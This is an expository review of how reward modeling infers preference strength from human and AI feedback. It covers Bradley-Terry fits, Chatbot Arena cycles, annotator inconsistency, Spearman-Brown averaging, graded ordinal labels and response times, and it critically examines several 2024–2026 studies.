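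Low attention increases the number of labels needed, even when the developer knows the multiplier. The information in one label about Δ is β²*q*(1 − *q*), where *q* is the probability of the choice, so near a 50-50 split, halving the multiplier roughly quadruples that number. Xing also derives a minimum number of labels for deciding which of two responses is better. For a 5% error rate and a true difference of 1, the minimum is 324 labels at a multiplier of 0.1 and 32,400 at a multiplier of 0.01.

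### Cycles in Chatbot Arena votes

Xing tested the cycle condition on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare anonymous answers from two language models. The items here are the models themselves, and the dataset had 57,477 contests between 64 of them. Xing dropped the ties (31% of the contests) and kept pairs of models with at least 100 decisive votes. The largest connected group had 32 models, 74 pairs and 15,001 votes.

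The cyclic part made up 4.2% of the total, measured by squared log-odds. Some of that is chance, since log-odds estimated from a finite sample of votes almost never sum to exactly zero around a loop. To find out how much, Xing simulated votes from the best-fitting Bradley-Terry model 2,000 times. The cyclic share averaged 2.5% and exceeded 3.5% in 5% of the simulations. The observed 4.2% has a *p*-value of 0.008, which is good evidence that the votes did not come from a single score per model.

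But the misfit is tiny. The best scores lose 0.0034 bits per comparison, about as much as predicting 53.4% for a pair that really splits evenly. Xing's rough correction for sampling noise reduces the loss to 0.0013 bits, equivalent to predicting about 52% for the same pair.

The result also weakens when ties count as half a win for each side. The *p*-value rises to 0.06 on the same pairs, and the excess is no longer significant when pairs with fewer votes are included. Xing suggests that ties are uninformative labels that dilute the effect. But voters probably call a tie most often when the answers are close or the difference is hidden. Those are the cases the theory is about, so a finding that depends on discarding ties is weak support for the theory.

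Pooling different people and prompts can also produce cycles, as Xing acknowledges. *Is Complexity the Problem?* (Si, 2026) shows how strong this effect can be, using an experiment in which 31 people chose between every pair of 17 snacks. KitKat beat M&M's 84% of the time, M&M's beat Fruit Snacks 58% of the time, and KitKat beat Fruit Snacks only 61% of the time. The log-odds around this loop sum to about 1.5. Comparing KitKat with Fruit Snacks might be unusually hard, or some people may always prefer chocolate and others fruit, with no one finding any of the choices difficult.

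Si tested the second explanation. If noise depends only on distance along one scale, and A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A should beat C at least as often as A beats B and at least as often as B beats C. The pooled choices violated this rule in 41.8% of the 680 sets of three snacks. When Si allowed for a mixture of people, each with their own scale, no violations remained. In a second dataset, on the similarity of images, the violation rate fell from 29.8% to 0.1%.

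A mixture is flexible, so a good fit doesn't prove that differences between people caused the violations. But a separate task in the snack experiment supports that explanation. Participants compared Fruit Snacks with a reference snack ten times, and M&M's with the same reference ten times. Of the 31 participants, 26 never changed their answer for either snack. Nine of those 26 preferred Fruit Snacks to the reference and the reference to M&M's, and six had the opposite preferences.

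Some patterns would still point to difficulty. Si shows that no mixture of this kind can produce a pattern where A beats B 90% of the time and B beats C 90% of the time, but A beats C only 60% of the time.

### Near-copies

Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, analyzed a much larger set of 1.8 million Arena votes on 129 models and also found that the multiplier varies. Votes between similar models were more lopsided than the models' scores imply, whereas an attention model would predict votes closer to even if voters struggle to tell the two apart. Relative to pairs of unrelated models, the multiplier was 1.37 for two versions of one model, 1.26 for two sizes in the same generation and 1.12 for other models from one company. Llama 3 70B, for instance, won 64.7% of its decisive votes against the smaller Llama 3 8B, while the two models' results against shared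 opponents implied 60.3%.

Related models seem to share much of their noise. A voter who dislikes a chatty tone marks down both versions equally, so her choice depends on the few details in which they differ. This shared noise corresponds to the correlation *r* in Thurstone's original equation, which his Case V sets to zero. If unrelated models have a correlation of 0, a multiplier of 1.37 implies a correlation of about 0.47 between related models. Psychologists were already reporting in the 1960s that people distinguish similar options more sharply.

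Voters called ties more often between versions of one model (44% of votes) than between unrelated models (35%), which suggests that they often saw no difference between the versions. This weakens one possible defense of the attention model, that near-copies should have a high multiplier because they are easy to compare, with less to read for differences. The equation with a varying multiplier fits these votes better than Bradley-Terry does, but the votes don't show that attention is what varies.

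This matters little for ranking whole models. When Bakshi and colleagues corrected for relatedness, the average model moved by 2.2 points on the leaderboard's Elo scale and the order barely changed, because about 89% of votes were between unrelated models. Reward models may be affected more, since annotators often compare two samples from the same language model, which are near-copies. In a dataset of human preferences between summaries, such pairs had a multiplier of 1.17, but the effect was not clear in the training portion alone, and Bakshi and colleagues call the question unresolved.

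### The same gap through 25 pairs of eyes

The true differences are unknown in both Arena studies. In Xing's second dataset, 25 people made 31,854 choices between two tilted bars, picking the one closer to a target angle. The experimenters set the angles, so they knew the true difference on every trial. They also recorded response times and eye movements.

Each participant's log-odds of choosing correctly rose with the gap, but the slopes ranged from 0.45 to 2.70. For a gap of one step, the least sensitive person would choose correctly about 61% of the time and the most sensitive about 94%. If the first person labeled one half of a dataset and the second labeled the other half, Bradley-Terry would infer gaps six times as large in the second half. The slopes show that multipliers vary, but not why, because they combine attention with eyesight and effort.

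Response times carried information that the choices lacked. A single choice gave 0.33 bits about which bar was closer but only 0.0001 bits about how much closer. A single response time gave 0.035 bits about the size of the gap, with the average falling from 2.2 seconds when the bars were equally close to 1.4 seconds at the largest gap. That is a small fraction of the 2-bit maximum for four possible sizes, but the response time doesn't depend on the choice itself. Kaufmann and colleagues use such signals to train reward models.

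Eye movements behaved like the default term. At a given gap, each extra second spent looking at one bar went with a 0.91 increase in the log-odds of choosing it, nearly as much as one step of real difference. Looking may not have caused the choice, since people may look longer at the bar they already favor. Judging angles is much simpler than judging chatbot answers, where a flaw may go unnoticed however long the annotator takes.

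### Earlier models of human error

Researchers in reward learning had worried about wrong models of human choice well before Xing. They call the multiplier a "rationality parameter" and usually treat it as a constant. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (Horter, Markham and colleagues, 2026) reviews earlier attempts to model choice more accurately. Shah and colleagues (2019) tried to learn people's decision procedures from their behavior and found that building in known biases helped. Chan and colleagues (2021) found that modeling structured irrationality could improve on assuming perfect rationality. Ghosal and colleagues (2022) fitted different parameters to different types of feedback, and Barnett and colleagues (2023) let the parameter vary between annotators.

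Horter and colleagues set the parameter separately for each label. They ask a language model how likely it is that a cognitive bias influenced the annotator's choice, and set the parameter lower when bias is more likely. They tested the method on questions designed to trigger biases, using simulated labels that favored the biased answer 75% of the time. They report that models trained with this method chose the unbiased answer more often than models trained in the usual way.

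The improvement has to come from the language model's assessments of which human judgements to trust. With three biased labels for every sound one, the sound answer gets the higher fitted score only if the sound labels' parameter is more than three times that of the biased labels. The method therefore works if the language model can already recognize the biased answers. Its assessments are used in place of the missing information about human values.

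### What would fix the distances?

Xing's negative result assumes that every comparison can have any multiplier and any default. Distances become measurable again if a researcher restricts the multipliers or collects data beyond pairwise choices.

Bakshi and colleagues classify each pair of models by relatedness before looking at any votes. They give each class a single multiplier, which they set to 1 for unrelated pairs. This leaves only three extra numbers to estimate, but it assumes that all unrelated pairs are equally noisy, which cannot be fully checked from the votes.

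*Tradeoffs and Comparison Complexity* (2024) suggests another restriction. In its model, the ease of a comparison depends on the difference in value divided by the dissimilarity of the options. Dissimilarity is a distance, so the distance between two options can't exceed the sum of their distances to a third. If log-odds are proportional to this ratio, Xing's example is impossible, because its multipliers imply distances of 1 between A and B, 0.2 between B and C, and 2 between A and C, when the last could be at most 1.2.

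Changing the log-odds for A over C from 1 to 1.1 makes the example possible again, and Bradley-Terry still ranks B above A. But for the distances to be consistent, A's lead over B must now be between about 7.8 and 12.2 times B's lead over C. Without the modest assumption about noise, that ratio could be anything. The assumption might not hold for hidden flaws, however, because two long proofs that differ in one line can be very hard to tell apart.

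Asking annotators to pick the best of three responses also helps. *Learning Correlated Reward Models* (Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2025) studies a version of Thurstone's model in which the noise can be correlated. It proves that no number of pairwise choices can reveal the correlations, but that choices among three can. Suppose three responses are equally good and two of them are near-copies. Every pair splits evenly, just as it would if all three were unrelated. But when annotators choose among all three, the near-copies split their votes and get about a quarter each instead of a third. If the noise is normal, three-way choices determine the values up to the choice of zero and unit. They do not help with an error that annotators overlook, because annotators will overlook it among three responses too.

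*Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser, 2026) considers noise that varies between prompts. Choices then reveal only the reward gap between two responses divided by the noise. Knowing how often one response seems better by at least a given margin can separate the gap from the noise. Suppose A seems better than B in 62% of comparisons (log-odds of 0.5). If A also seems better by at least one point in 50% of comparisons, the gap is 1 and the noise is 2. If it does so in only 38%, the gap is 0.5 and the noise is 1.

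Khorasani and colleagues prove that known margins determine the noise unless adding a fixed bonus to each response could explain them all. A single comparison can always be explained this way, and most prompts in their training data have only one pair of responses. Their method therefore estimates the noise from features of the prompt, and they do not claim that the estimate equals the true noise. The margins must also be known in units of reward, but an annotator who marks one answer "much better" does not specify a number of points. By default, Khorasani and colleagues space such grades equally.

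## How consistent are human ratings and comparisons?

Inferred distances are measured in units of the inconsistency in people's choices, so the size and source of that inconsistency matter. Suppose an annotator gives a chatbot answer 70 out of 100 when 60 would reflect its quality. She may have misread a line and would give another score tomorrow, which is random error. She may score everything generously, which is a stable personal habit in using the scale. The answer may be long, and nearly all annotators may overrate long answers, which is a shared bias. Or she may have had no view until she had to give a score, and then formed one on the spot from whatever came to mind.

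Asking the same person the same question again reveals random error and many of the judgements formed on the spot. Comparing different people's answers also reveals differences in how they use the scale. Neither check reveals a bias that everyone shares, because it affects every score in the same way.

### The same question three days later

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of chatbots that store facts about their users, includes a small repeat test. In the main part of the study, 87 people compared pairs of answers to questions they had once asked ChatGPT. One answer in each pair drew on stored facts about the person and the other did not. Participants recorded their preferences on a five-point scale with "about the same" in the middle. Three days later, ten of them judged 75 of the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices.

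They preferred the same response both times in 51 of the 75 pairs (68.0%). Agreement was 73.9% (34 of 46) when the first judgement was "much better" and 58.6% (17 of 29) when it was "slightly better". The researchers considered the slight preferences too inconsistent and tested their models only on the strong ones.

That decision may be sensible, but the repeat test is too small to justify it. The gap between the two grades is 15.3 percentage points with a standard error of 11.2, so its 95% interval runs from about −7 to 37. If both grades were equally repeatable, samples of this size would show a gap at least this large about one time in six. The uncertainty is probably greater than this, because all the pairs came from only ten people, so one erratic participant would affect several of them.

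The overall figure is harder to dismiss because the participants were judging answers to their own questions and the researchers had picked pairs that differed substantially.

### From agreement to noise

Suppose that a participant favors one particular response with probability *p* each time, regardless of what she chose before. She agrees with herself if she picks that response twice or the other one twice, which has probability

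*p*² + (1 − *p*)².

Setting this to 0.68 gives *p* = 0.8, or a Bradley-Terry gap of 1.39. With only 75 pairs, the 95% interval for agreement is roughly 57% to 79%, which puts *p* between 0.69 and 0.88.

This calculation assumes that *p* is the same for every pair. Participants might instead have had firm views on 36% of the pairs and guessed on the other 64%. Agreement would then be 0.36 + 0.64 × 0.5, which is also 68%. A reward model should learn a moderate gap for every pair if *p* is constant, but large gaps for about a third of the pairs and no gap for the rest if participants guessed on those.

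A third judgement of each pair would not help distinguish these cases, because all three judgements would match 52% of the time in both. Four judgements would all match 41% of the time if the noise were even and 44% if it were uneven. Detecting that difference reliably would take more than 1,000 pairs.

The calculation also assumes that nobody answered "about the same" on the repeat. The published rates count a pair as agreement only if the participant preferred the same response twice, so a tie on the repeat lowers agreement as much as a reversal does. In the main study, 18% of judgements were ties. If the same share of repeats were ties, agreement among the remaining pairs would be 83% and *p* would be about 0.9. But if participants remembered their earlier choices, the judgements would look more repeatable than they were.

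A reward model's accuracy can exceed the rate at which people repeat their own choices on a retest. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* reports that its model predicted 72.8% of the strong preferences, which it describes as approaching the 73.9% retest rate. But noise in either of two judgements can lower the retest rate, while accuracy compares a prediction with only one noisy judgement. If every pair were equally noisy, 73.9% agreement would imply that people give their usual answer about 85% of the time, and a model that always predicted that answer would be right equally often. The maximum accuracy would fall to 74% only if people always gave the same answer on some pairs and guessed on all the others.

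### Similar prompts, different scores

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that many annotations may not reflect a preference at all. They draw on survey research dating back to 1964, when Philip Converse found that people's answers on several political issues correlated only weakly with their own earlier answers. Many respondents seemed to answer without having an opinion, perhaps to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. Researchers call such answers "non-attitudes". Later work by Paul Slovic and others described people who do have relevant values but construct a preference when asked, so the wording or the order of the options can change it.

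Ghafouri and colleagues looked for these effects in two existing feedback datasets. In PRISM, people scored chatbot answers during conversations. In PluriHarms, 100 people rated the harmfulness of prompts from 0 to 100. The researchers used a numerical measure of text similarity to find similar prompts that the same person had rated, and counted a pair as inconsistent if the two scores differed by at least 15 points. By this test, the median annotator was inconsistent on 56.4% of similar pairs in PRISM and 36.7% in PluriHarms.

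The pooled rates are 19.9% for PRISM (136 of 683 pairs) and 35.7% for PluriHarms (240 of 673). However, in a robustness check in the same paper, 54.9% of 43,933 similar PRISM pairs were classed as inconsistent. The 19.9% and the 56.4% therefore seem to come from different sets of pairs.

All these rates probably overstate inconsistency, because similar prompts still differ, and a chatbot can answer even identical prompts differently. In 71 of the 136 inconsistent PRISM pairs, the prompts or the responses differed, and an annotator should score a better response higher. The PluriHarms figure comes from only seven pairs of prompts, and the researchers thought that four of them differed in harmfulness. In about 106 of the 240 inconsistent cases, the annotator gave the higher score to the prompt that the researchers also considered more harmful.

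In 44 of the 136 cases in PRISM, the same person scored the same answer by the same model to the same prompt more than once, and the scores differed by 35 points on average. One person gave a routine greeting scores of 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Ghafouri and colleagues attribute 25 of the 44 cases to non-attitudes, 14 to constructed preferences, four to task errors such as not reading the answer, and one to a real but unsettled view.

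The researchers can't separate these causes from the scores alone, so their classification depends on their opinion of whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about the content. They analyzed only cases with large differences and acknowledge that they cannot estimate how common each cause is. Some of the differences may be reasonable, because PRISM's scores reflect the whole conversation. For example, one annotator gave a chatbot's reply to a thank-you 100 once and 50 another time, but the chatbot's earlier advice may have been better in the first conversation.

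### Errors that cancel and errors that don't

Three of the seven PluriHarms pairs make nearly the same request in different words. They show the difference between individual error and shared bias.

| Subject of the two prompts | Mean harm score, first wording | Mean harm score, second wording | Annotators who moved more than 30 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Education of Goldman Sachs executives | 6.2 | 6.2 | 5.0% |
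| Finding weaknesses in an app | 48.2 | 49.3 | 22.2% |
| Overriding a reactor's safety systems | 79.6 | 64.7 | 24.2% |

The app and reactor prompts produced similar numbers of large swings. For the app, upward and downward swings nearly cancelled, so the means differ by only about one point. For the reactor, the averages of 91 people still differ by 15 points. Recruiting more annotators would make each reactor average more precise but would not remove the difference between them.

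That difference is a bias only if the two requests are equivalent. One asks how to increase reactivity rapidly while ignoring alarms, and the other asks how to maximize power output while suppressing automatic shutdown. A thoughtful annotator could find the first more sinister, so part of the 15-point difference may reflect considered judgement.

Ghafouri and colleagues also report that the more consistent half of annotators gave harm scores averaging 13.2 points higher than the other half, and that removing the most inconsistent annotators changed the majority classification of 18.6% of prompts. They measure inconsistency by how much a person's scores vary across prompts on one theme, relative to a baseline for that person. But prompts on a theme are not equally harmful, so someone who gives every privacy prompt 95 may look more consistent than someone who separates minor intrusions from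 serious ones, unless the baseline fully corrects for this. The result shows that the choice of annotators matters, but not that the filtered scores are more accurate.

Ghafouri and colleagues object to absorbing these problems into a richer noise model, with a parameter for each annotator or item, because the problems need different remedies: a developer should discard non-attitudes but rewrite a form that produces errors. Consistency checks can also miss some problems. For example, an annotator who always reads "helpful" as "informative" will pass every repeat test, even if the developer meant "practical".

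### Ratings against rankings

In 1971 the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic reported that people sometimes choose A over B but put a higher number on B. In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) looked for similar contradictions in feedback on answers from Alpaca-7B, a small early chatbot. Annotators rated single answers from 1 to 7. Separately, annotators compared pairs of the same answers and could call the two equal.

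Across 500 human comparisons, the two formats gave the same result 40.6% of the time and opposite winners 14.2% of the time. In the other 45%, one format gave a tie and the other a winner, which can easily happen when two slightly different answers get the same score on a seven-point scale. Where both formats gave a winner, the winners differed about a third of the time. Bansal and colleagues count both kinds of mismatch as disagreement, about 60% in total.

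Ordinary disagreement between people could account for much of this. Bansal and colleagues also checked one annotator's comparisons against the majority verdict of three others. Agreement was 62.7%, counting half credit when only one side said "equal". Scoring ratings against rankings by the same rule gives 40.6 + 45.0/2, or 63.1%. Changing the format therefore produced about as much disagreement as changing the annotator, although a majority of three is more stable than a single judgement.

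An agreement rate between 60% and 70% is weak evidence that annotators have different values. Two people with identical preferences who each independently pick the option they prefer 80% of the time would agree on only 68% of pairs.

Some of the annotators' explanations suggest that the format did affect their judgments. For one pair, those who compared the answers preferred the denser one, while those who rated it marked it down for its density. Bansal and colleagues also trained reward models on ratings and on rankings from GPT-3.5-Turbo, and used each to pick the best of 64 answers. When people compared the chosen answers with a reference model's, the rankings-trained system improved on the original chatbot's win rate by 11.2 percentage points and the ratings-trained system by 5.3. When people rated the answers instead, the improvements were 4.3 and 5.0 points. The ratings-trained system's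 0.7-point lead is well within sampling error for 553 prompts, so the main result of the second evaluation is that the advantage of rankings disappeared.

A later experiment found a similar mismatch in AI judges. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, had two older OpenAI models compare and score 29 pairs of good answers. The average gap between the scores was 0.19 points for one model and 0.36 for the other on a ten-point scale. Yet for at least half of the questions, each model gave the same verdict in over 90% of 50 comparisons. An answer can therefore win consistently without being much better. This may be because comparison reveals small differences that rounding hides, or because it turns a trivial preference into a confident verdict.

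### What averaging repairs

If annotators' errors are independent, averaging their ratings cancels part of the error. Let *V* be the variance of true quality across the items and *E* the variance of one rater's error. The reliability of a single rating is

*r* = *V* / (*V* + *E*),

the share of the variation in scores that comes from the items themselves. Averaging *k* raters leaves *V* alone and divides *E* by *k*. This gives the Spearman-Brown formula for the reliability of the average:

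*R* = *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*).

A single-rater reliability of 0.3 rises to 0.68 with five raters and 0.90 with twenty. Reaching 0.95 takes 45.

Differences in how people use the scale matter little for these averages if the same people rate every item, since a generous rater then raises all the scores alike. If different people rate different items, a generous rater raises only some of the scores, which adds error unless the developer first normalizes each person's ratings.

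If ratings are highly reliable, another panel would produce similar averages, but the gaps between those averages may not match the gaps in quality. Suppose three answers have true qualities of 1, 4 and 9, and every annotator reports the square root plus some random error. The averages will approach 1, 2 and 3. The true gaps are 3 and 5, but the measured gaps are both 1, and adding annotators won't correct this. The top of the scale can also hide differences, because averaging can't show which of two answers is better if everyone gives both the maximum score. About 80% of the human ratings that Bansal and colleagues collected were above the midpoint of the scale, and many were 7, the maximum.

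Averaging choices can also distort the size of the reward gap, because Bradley-Terry measures the gap relative to the noise in the choices. When annotators prefer A with a probability of 0.8, the majority of five independent votes favors A 94% of the time. The majority vote therefore ranks the options more reliably, but training on it as a single label increases the inferred gap from 1.39 to 2.79, even though A is no better than before. Keeping all five votes avoids this.

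Non-attitudes distort distances in the opposite direction, by shrinking them. Suppose half the annotators prefer A 90% of the time and the other half guess. A then wins 70% of the pooled votes, so the inferred gap falls from 2.20 to 0.85. A low attention multiplier would shrink the gap in the same way, so a researcher could not identify the cause from the votes alone.

### Near-perfect agreement

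Some studies report far higher consistency. In *LLMAdBench*, Ai, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked people where an advertisement should go in a chatbot's answer: before it, early in it, late in it or after it. They randomly split 258 conversations into halves and fitted a version of the Bradley-Terry model to each half. The reliability of the overall preference scores was 0.975 for advertisements with a "sponsored" label and 0.966 for those without.

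Those figures describe four pooled scores, not individual judgements. Each half has about 774 comparisons, and each placement appears in about 387 of them. By the Spearman-Brown formula, even a reliability of 0.05 for one comparison would rise to 0.95 over 387. The individual labels do seem noisy. A model that Ai and colleagues trained on the human judgements had to predict A, B or tie, and it correctly predicted only 51% of new labels with the "sponsored" mark and 56% without it. The model's own limitations may account for some of the errors.

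In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (Tiwari, 2026), nine people scored 300 answers from a small GPT-2 model on a scale from 0 to 100. Tiwari reports a reliability of 0.996 for the average of all nine, the same value that the Spearman-Brown formula gives. Pooling does not explain this result, because the average correlation between two raters' scores was already 0.967.

A wide spread of quality could explain some of this agreement, because a larger *V* raises *r* even if the raters are no more precise. A small model's answers might well range from correct to nonsensical. But spread alone would raise reliability from 0.3 to 0.967 only if the standard deviation of quality were 8.3 times as large.

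Tiwari does not report the spread of the human scores, but the scale limits how much that spread can explain. A correlation of 0.967 implies that the standard deviation of a rater's error is about 18% of the standard deviation of quality. On a scale from 0 to 100, the standard deviation of quality cannot exceed 50, so that of the error can be at most about 9 points. If the standard deviation of quality were a less extreme 25, that of the error would be under 5 points. By contrast, one in six PluriHarms annotators changed their ratings by more than 30 points between nearly equivalent prompts.

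The GPT-2 raters must therefore have been unusually precise as well. The task may have helped, since half the answers were 77 characters or shorter and many of the questions asked for a fact or a calculation. Agreement on such answers is weak evidence that raters would agree on long or value-laden ones.

### AI judges

Developers increasingly use language models in place of annotators, but these judges are not always consistent either. In Yagubyan's experiment, an average of 13.6% of verdicts differed from the most common verdict on the same question, and a majority vote needed 11 trials to match the 50-trial result 95% of the time. The corresponding human figure is 1 − *p*, about 20% in the three-day repeat test, but the two rates are not directly comparable because Yagubyan deliberately chose close pairs. When Ai and colleagues swapped the order of the two answers, eight newer models failed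 to adjust their verdicts accordingly in 31.4% of cases on average, and the best model failed in 24.4%. A consistent judge can still agree poorly with people. In Tiwari's study, LLaMA-3-8B gave 97.3% of the answers the same score three times in a row, but its scores had a correlation of only 0.275 with the human average.

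## Can graded answers, response times or prices measure distance?

Averaging more choices makes a win rate more precise, but a win rate measures how reliably people choose, not how much they care. Developers can get evidence of preference strength from a single judgement by asking annotators to grade how much better one response is, recording how long each choice takes, or asking how much money an improvement is worth. To turn any of these into a distance, they have to assume something about how people use grades, time or money.

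### Steps that developers choose

The grades "slightly better", "better" and "significantly better" are ordered, but the steps between them may not be equal, as with the points on a rating form. An annotator might use "slightly better" for anything from a misplaced comma to a missing paragraph, and keep "significantly better" for cases where the other answer is dangerous or useless.

Developers who train on grades have usually picked the step sizes between grades by hand. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes three such methods. One, which the developers of Llama 2 tried, subtracts a margin from the preferred response's lead in reward before computing the usual loss. Another treats each grade as a probability that the preferred response is better. The table gives example values for both, with the log-odds that the probabilities imply.

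| Grade | Margin | Assumed probability | Implied gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Significantly better | 3 | 0.95 | 2.94 |
| Better | 2 | 0.85 | 1.73 |
| Slightly better | 1 | 0.75 | 1.10 |
| Negligibly better | 0 | 0.65 | 0.62 |

With the margins, the loss for a lead of 2 on a "significantly better" pair is 1.31 instead of 0.13, so training increases the lead. With the probabilities, the top grade corresponds to a lead 4.8 times as large as the bottom grade does. If the developer had assigned the top grade 0.99 instead of 0.95, that ratio would be 7.4, and the annotators' answers provide no basis for choosing between the two values.

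The remaining method multiplies the loss by 3, 2 or 1 according to the grade. This affects A's fitted lead when labels conflict. If one annotator strongly prefers A and another slightly prefers B, A gets three quarters of the weight and a lead of 1.10. If both prefer A, the loss keeps falling as A's lead grows, so no finite lead is best, whatever the weights.

### Learning the thresholds

Afsharrad and colleagues instead estimate the step sizes from the grades, using ordinal regression, a standard statistical method for ordered categories. They treat a grade as a coarse report of a continuous quantity. Let *s* be the difference between two responses' rewards. The annotator perceives *s* plus some logistic noise, and her grade depends on which thresholds that total falls between. If ζₖ is the upper threshold of grade *k*, then

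P(grade *k* or lower) = σ(ζₖ − *s*).

Suppose thresholds at −3, −1, 1 and 3 separate the grades "much worse", "slightly worse", "about equal", "slightly better" and "much better". When *s* is 2, annotators choose "much better" 27% of the time, "slightly better" 46%, "about equal" 22%, and one of the two "worse" grades 5%. Training adjusts the thresholds and the reward model together to maximize the probability of the observed grades.

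Grades can measure large gaps much more efficiently than choices. A gap of 4.60 gives a 99% win rate, which barely changes if the gap grows. But with a threshold of 3 for "much better", annotators would give that grade 83% of the time, and this rate still rises noticeably as the gap grows. If the threshold were known, reducing the standard error of the estimated gap to 0.1 would take about 700 grades, compared with about 10,000 plain choices.

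Grades can also separate the spelling slip from the dangerous medical advice. Annotators reject both almost every time, but they can call one difference slight and the other large. The model then puts the medical gap above the top threshold. The grades don't show how far above, because the top grade has no upper limit. Annotators would choose that grade whether the advice was twice as bad as the slip or a thousand times as bad.

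The thresholds are also only as meaningful as the noise model, which assumes everyone shares one set of thresholds and again uses the noise in people's judgements as its unit. Annotators might also perceive differences that aren't proportional to the true ones. Suppose they grade the square root of the true difference, and A leads B by 4 and B leads C by 4. They would perceive each of those leads as 2, but A's lead over C as 2.83 rather than the sum, 4. No single set of rewards can produce all three perceived leads, so comparisons among three responses would expose the problem. It would go undetected if each prompt had only one pair.

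### A unit set by a penalty

Afsharrad and colleagues prove that the method has no natural unit when the model can fit every label. If every reward difference lies between the thresholds for its label, then doubling all the rewards and thresholds lowers the loss, and doubling them again lowers it further. Contradictory labels would prevent this, as the ten dissenters did in the Bradley-Terry example, but a large network trained on one label per pair may be able to fit every label.

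The researchers therefore add a penalty proportional to the sum of the squared thresholds. In one training run, the thresholds kept growing without the penalty but settled with it, and a heavier penalty made them settle sooner. The penalty then helps determine the unit, and because it penalizes the outer thresholds most, it may also change the ratios between steps.

The researchers also tested a version that assumes symmetry, so that "A is much better" lies as far from zero as "B is much better", which halves the number of thresholds. They trained three language models on two datasets with seven grades and scored them on two benchmarks. The symmetric version had the highest overall score of six methods in 7 of the 12 comparisons. Against the best hand-set method, its results ranged from a lead of 0.843 to 0.802 to a deficit of 0.768 to 0.807. Each configuration used a single random seed.

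Those benchmarks check only whether the better response gets the higher score, so they are weak evidence about distance. Predicting the grade is a more relevant test. On 448 new examples, the symmetric model predicted the exact grade 29.7% of the time and came within one grade 72.5% of the time. The best results for reward models with hand-set steps, using thresholds fitted after training, were 16.1% and 48.7%. On the other dataset, the symmetric method reached about 55% and 85%. The model has therefore learned something about how annotators grade, but predicting grades well doesn't make the steps between them equal in value.

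Two other results are weaker evidence than they look. The symmetric model's mistakes on one benchmark had an average margin of 0.50 reward points, compared with 3.83 for plain Bradley-Terry. But these margins are raw differences, and the penalty keeps the symmetric model's rewards small. Halving any model's rewards would halve its margins without correcting any mistakes. The researchers also moved every training label up or down one grade at random, and the benchmark average stayed between 0.808 and 0.846, compared with 0.843 with clean labels. They present this as robustness to noise, but it also suggests that the benchmark hardly depends on the fine detail in the grades.

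### "Slightly better" as a forecast

Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*, give grades a numerical meaning. They note that Llama's developers collected four grades for Llama 3, then merged the top two and discarded the rest. They instead propose telling annotators that "better" means 100% of the population would prefer the response, "slightly better" means 75%, and a tie means 50%. The loss uses these numbers in place of the usual 1 or 0, so a tie pulls the two responses' scores together and no label has to be discarded.

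They assume only that the labels are right on average. If 80% of people prefer A, the labels for that pair must average 0.8, although any one label may be far off. They compare this to Francis Galton's report of a competition to guess the weight of an ox, in which the average of 787 guesses was within a pound of the true weight.

Under this assumption, finer grades reduce noise. Suppose the true figure is 80%. A plain choice is 1 with probability 0.8 and 0 otherwise, so its variance is 0.16. If annotators can also mark a tie, a label might be 1 with probability 0.6 and 0.5 with probability 0.4. The average is still 0.8, but the variance falls to 0.06, so one such label is as precise as the average of about 2.7 plain choices.

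Liu and colleagues also prove that every labeling system that meets the assumption gives the same expected loss for any reward model. So with unlimited data, graded labels would lead to the same scores as plain choices. They measure the population's win rate from less data, but they don't measure anything else, so the spelling slip and the dangerous advice would still get the same label.

The assumption is demanding because annotators have to forecast other people's preferences as well as report their own. Someone who feels sure may overestimate how many people agree with her, and if most annotators do this, averaging won't correct it. The experiments do not test this, because the labels came from a 27-billion-parameter reward model rather than from people. In these simulations, finer labels gave more accurate reward models, and including some ties helped.

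### Ratings as an order only

Another approach uses only the order of the grades and assumes nothing about their spacing. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor, 2026) does this for simulated robots. People watch a short stretch of behavior and rate it on a scale such as "bad", "neutral" and "good". The algorithm repeatedly draws one stretch with each rating, adds up the predicted rewards in each stretch, and ranks the totals. The loss is the mean squared difference between these ranks and the human ratings. If the ratings are 1, 2 and 0 and the predicted ranks are 0, 2 and 1, the loss is (1 + 0 + 1)/3, or 0.67. Because ranks change in sudden jumps, the researchers train the network with a smooth approximation of them.

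An earlier method by White and colleagues assigns each class an interval of predicted totals and pulls each example's total towards the middle of its interval. Kharyal and colleagues prove that this can rule out the person's true reward function, since two "good" performances need not be equally good. A reward function minimises their own loss exactly when it gives every higher-rated example a higher total than every lower-rated one. This doesn't rule out the true reward function, but any spacing of the totals that keeps the order fits equally well.

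Rankings can still reveal something about distance when rewards add up over time. Suppose each step a robot takes can be good, fair or bad, and later rewards are not discounted. If a person prefers one good step and one bad step to two fair steps, the gap in reward between good and fair must be larger than the gap between fair and bad. This method doesn't work when a chatbot's whole response gets a single score, because there are no separate rewards to add up.

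The proof assumes that people rate without error. In a study, eight people gave 100 ratings each for one or both of two robot tasks. They used between 4 and 12 rating classes and often gave different ratings to behavior that the task's built-in reward scored about the same. They may have made errors or cared about something the built-in reward leaves out. The order-based method still trained better robots than the earlier one on both tasks.

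Luu, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning to Effectively Leverage Feedback from Large Vision-Language Models*, show how the earlier method sets its spacing. It moves the class boundaries until the number of examples predicted in each class matches the number of ratings in that class. If most of the robot's early attempts are bad, the "bad" class must hold most of the examples. The width of a step therefore depends on the mix of behavior in the batch as well as on value. Luu and colleagues found that unbalanced batches made training unstable, and they corrected this by drawing examples from every class. Their ratings came from an AI model, so the results don't show how people space their grades.

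### Ranking comparisons by speed

Annotators need no extra effort to provide response times, and people tend to decide faster when one option is much better, as they did when judging tilted bars. But a response time is hard to convert into a distance. One annotator may take 2 seconds over an easy choice and 4 over a hard one, while a slower colleague takes 6 and 12. If a developer pooled their times, the first person's hard choices would look like stronger preferences than the second person's easy ones.

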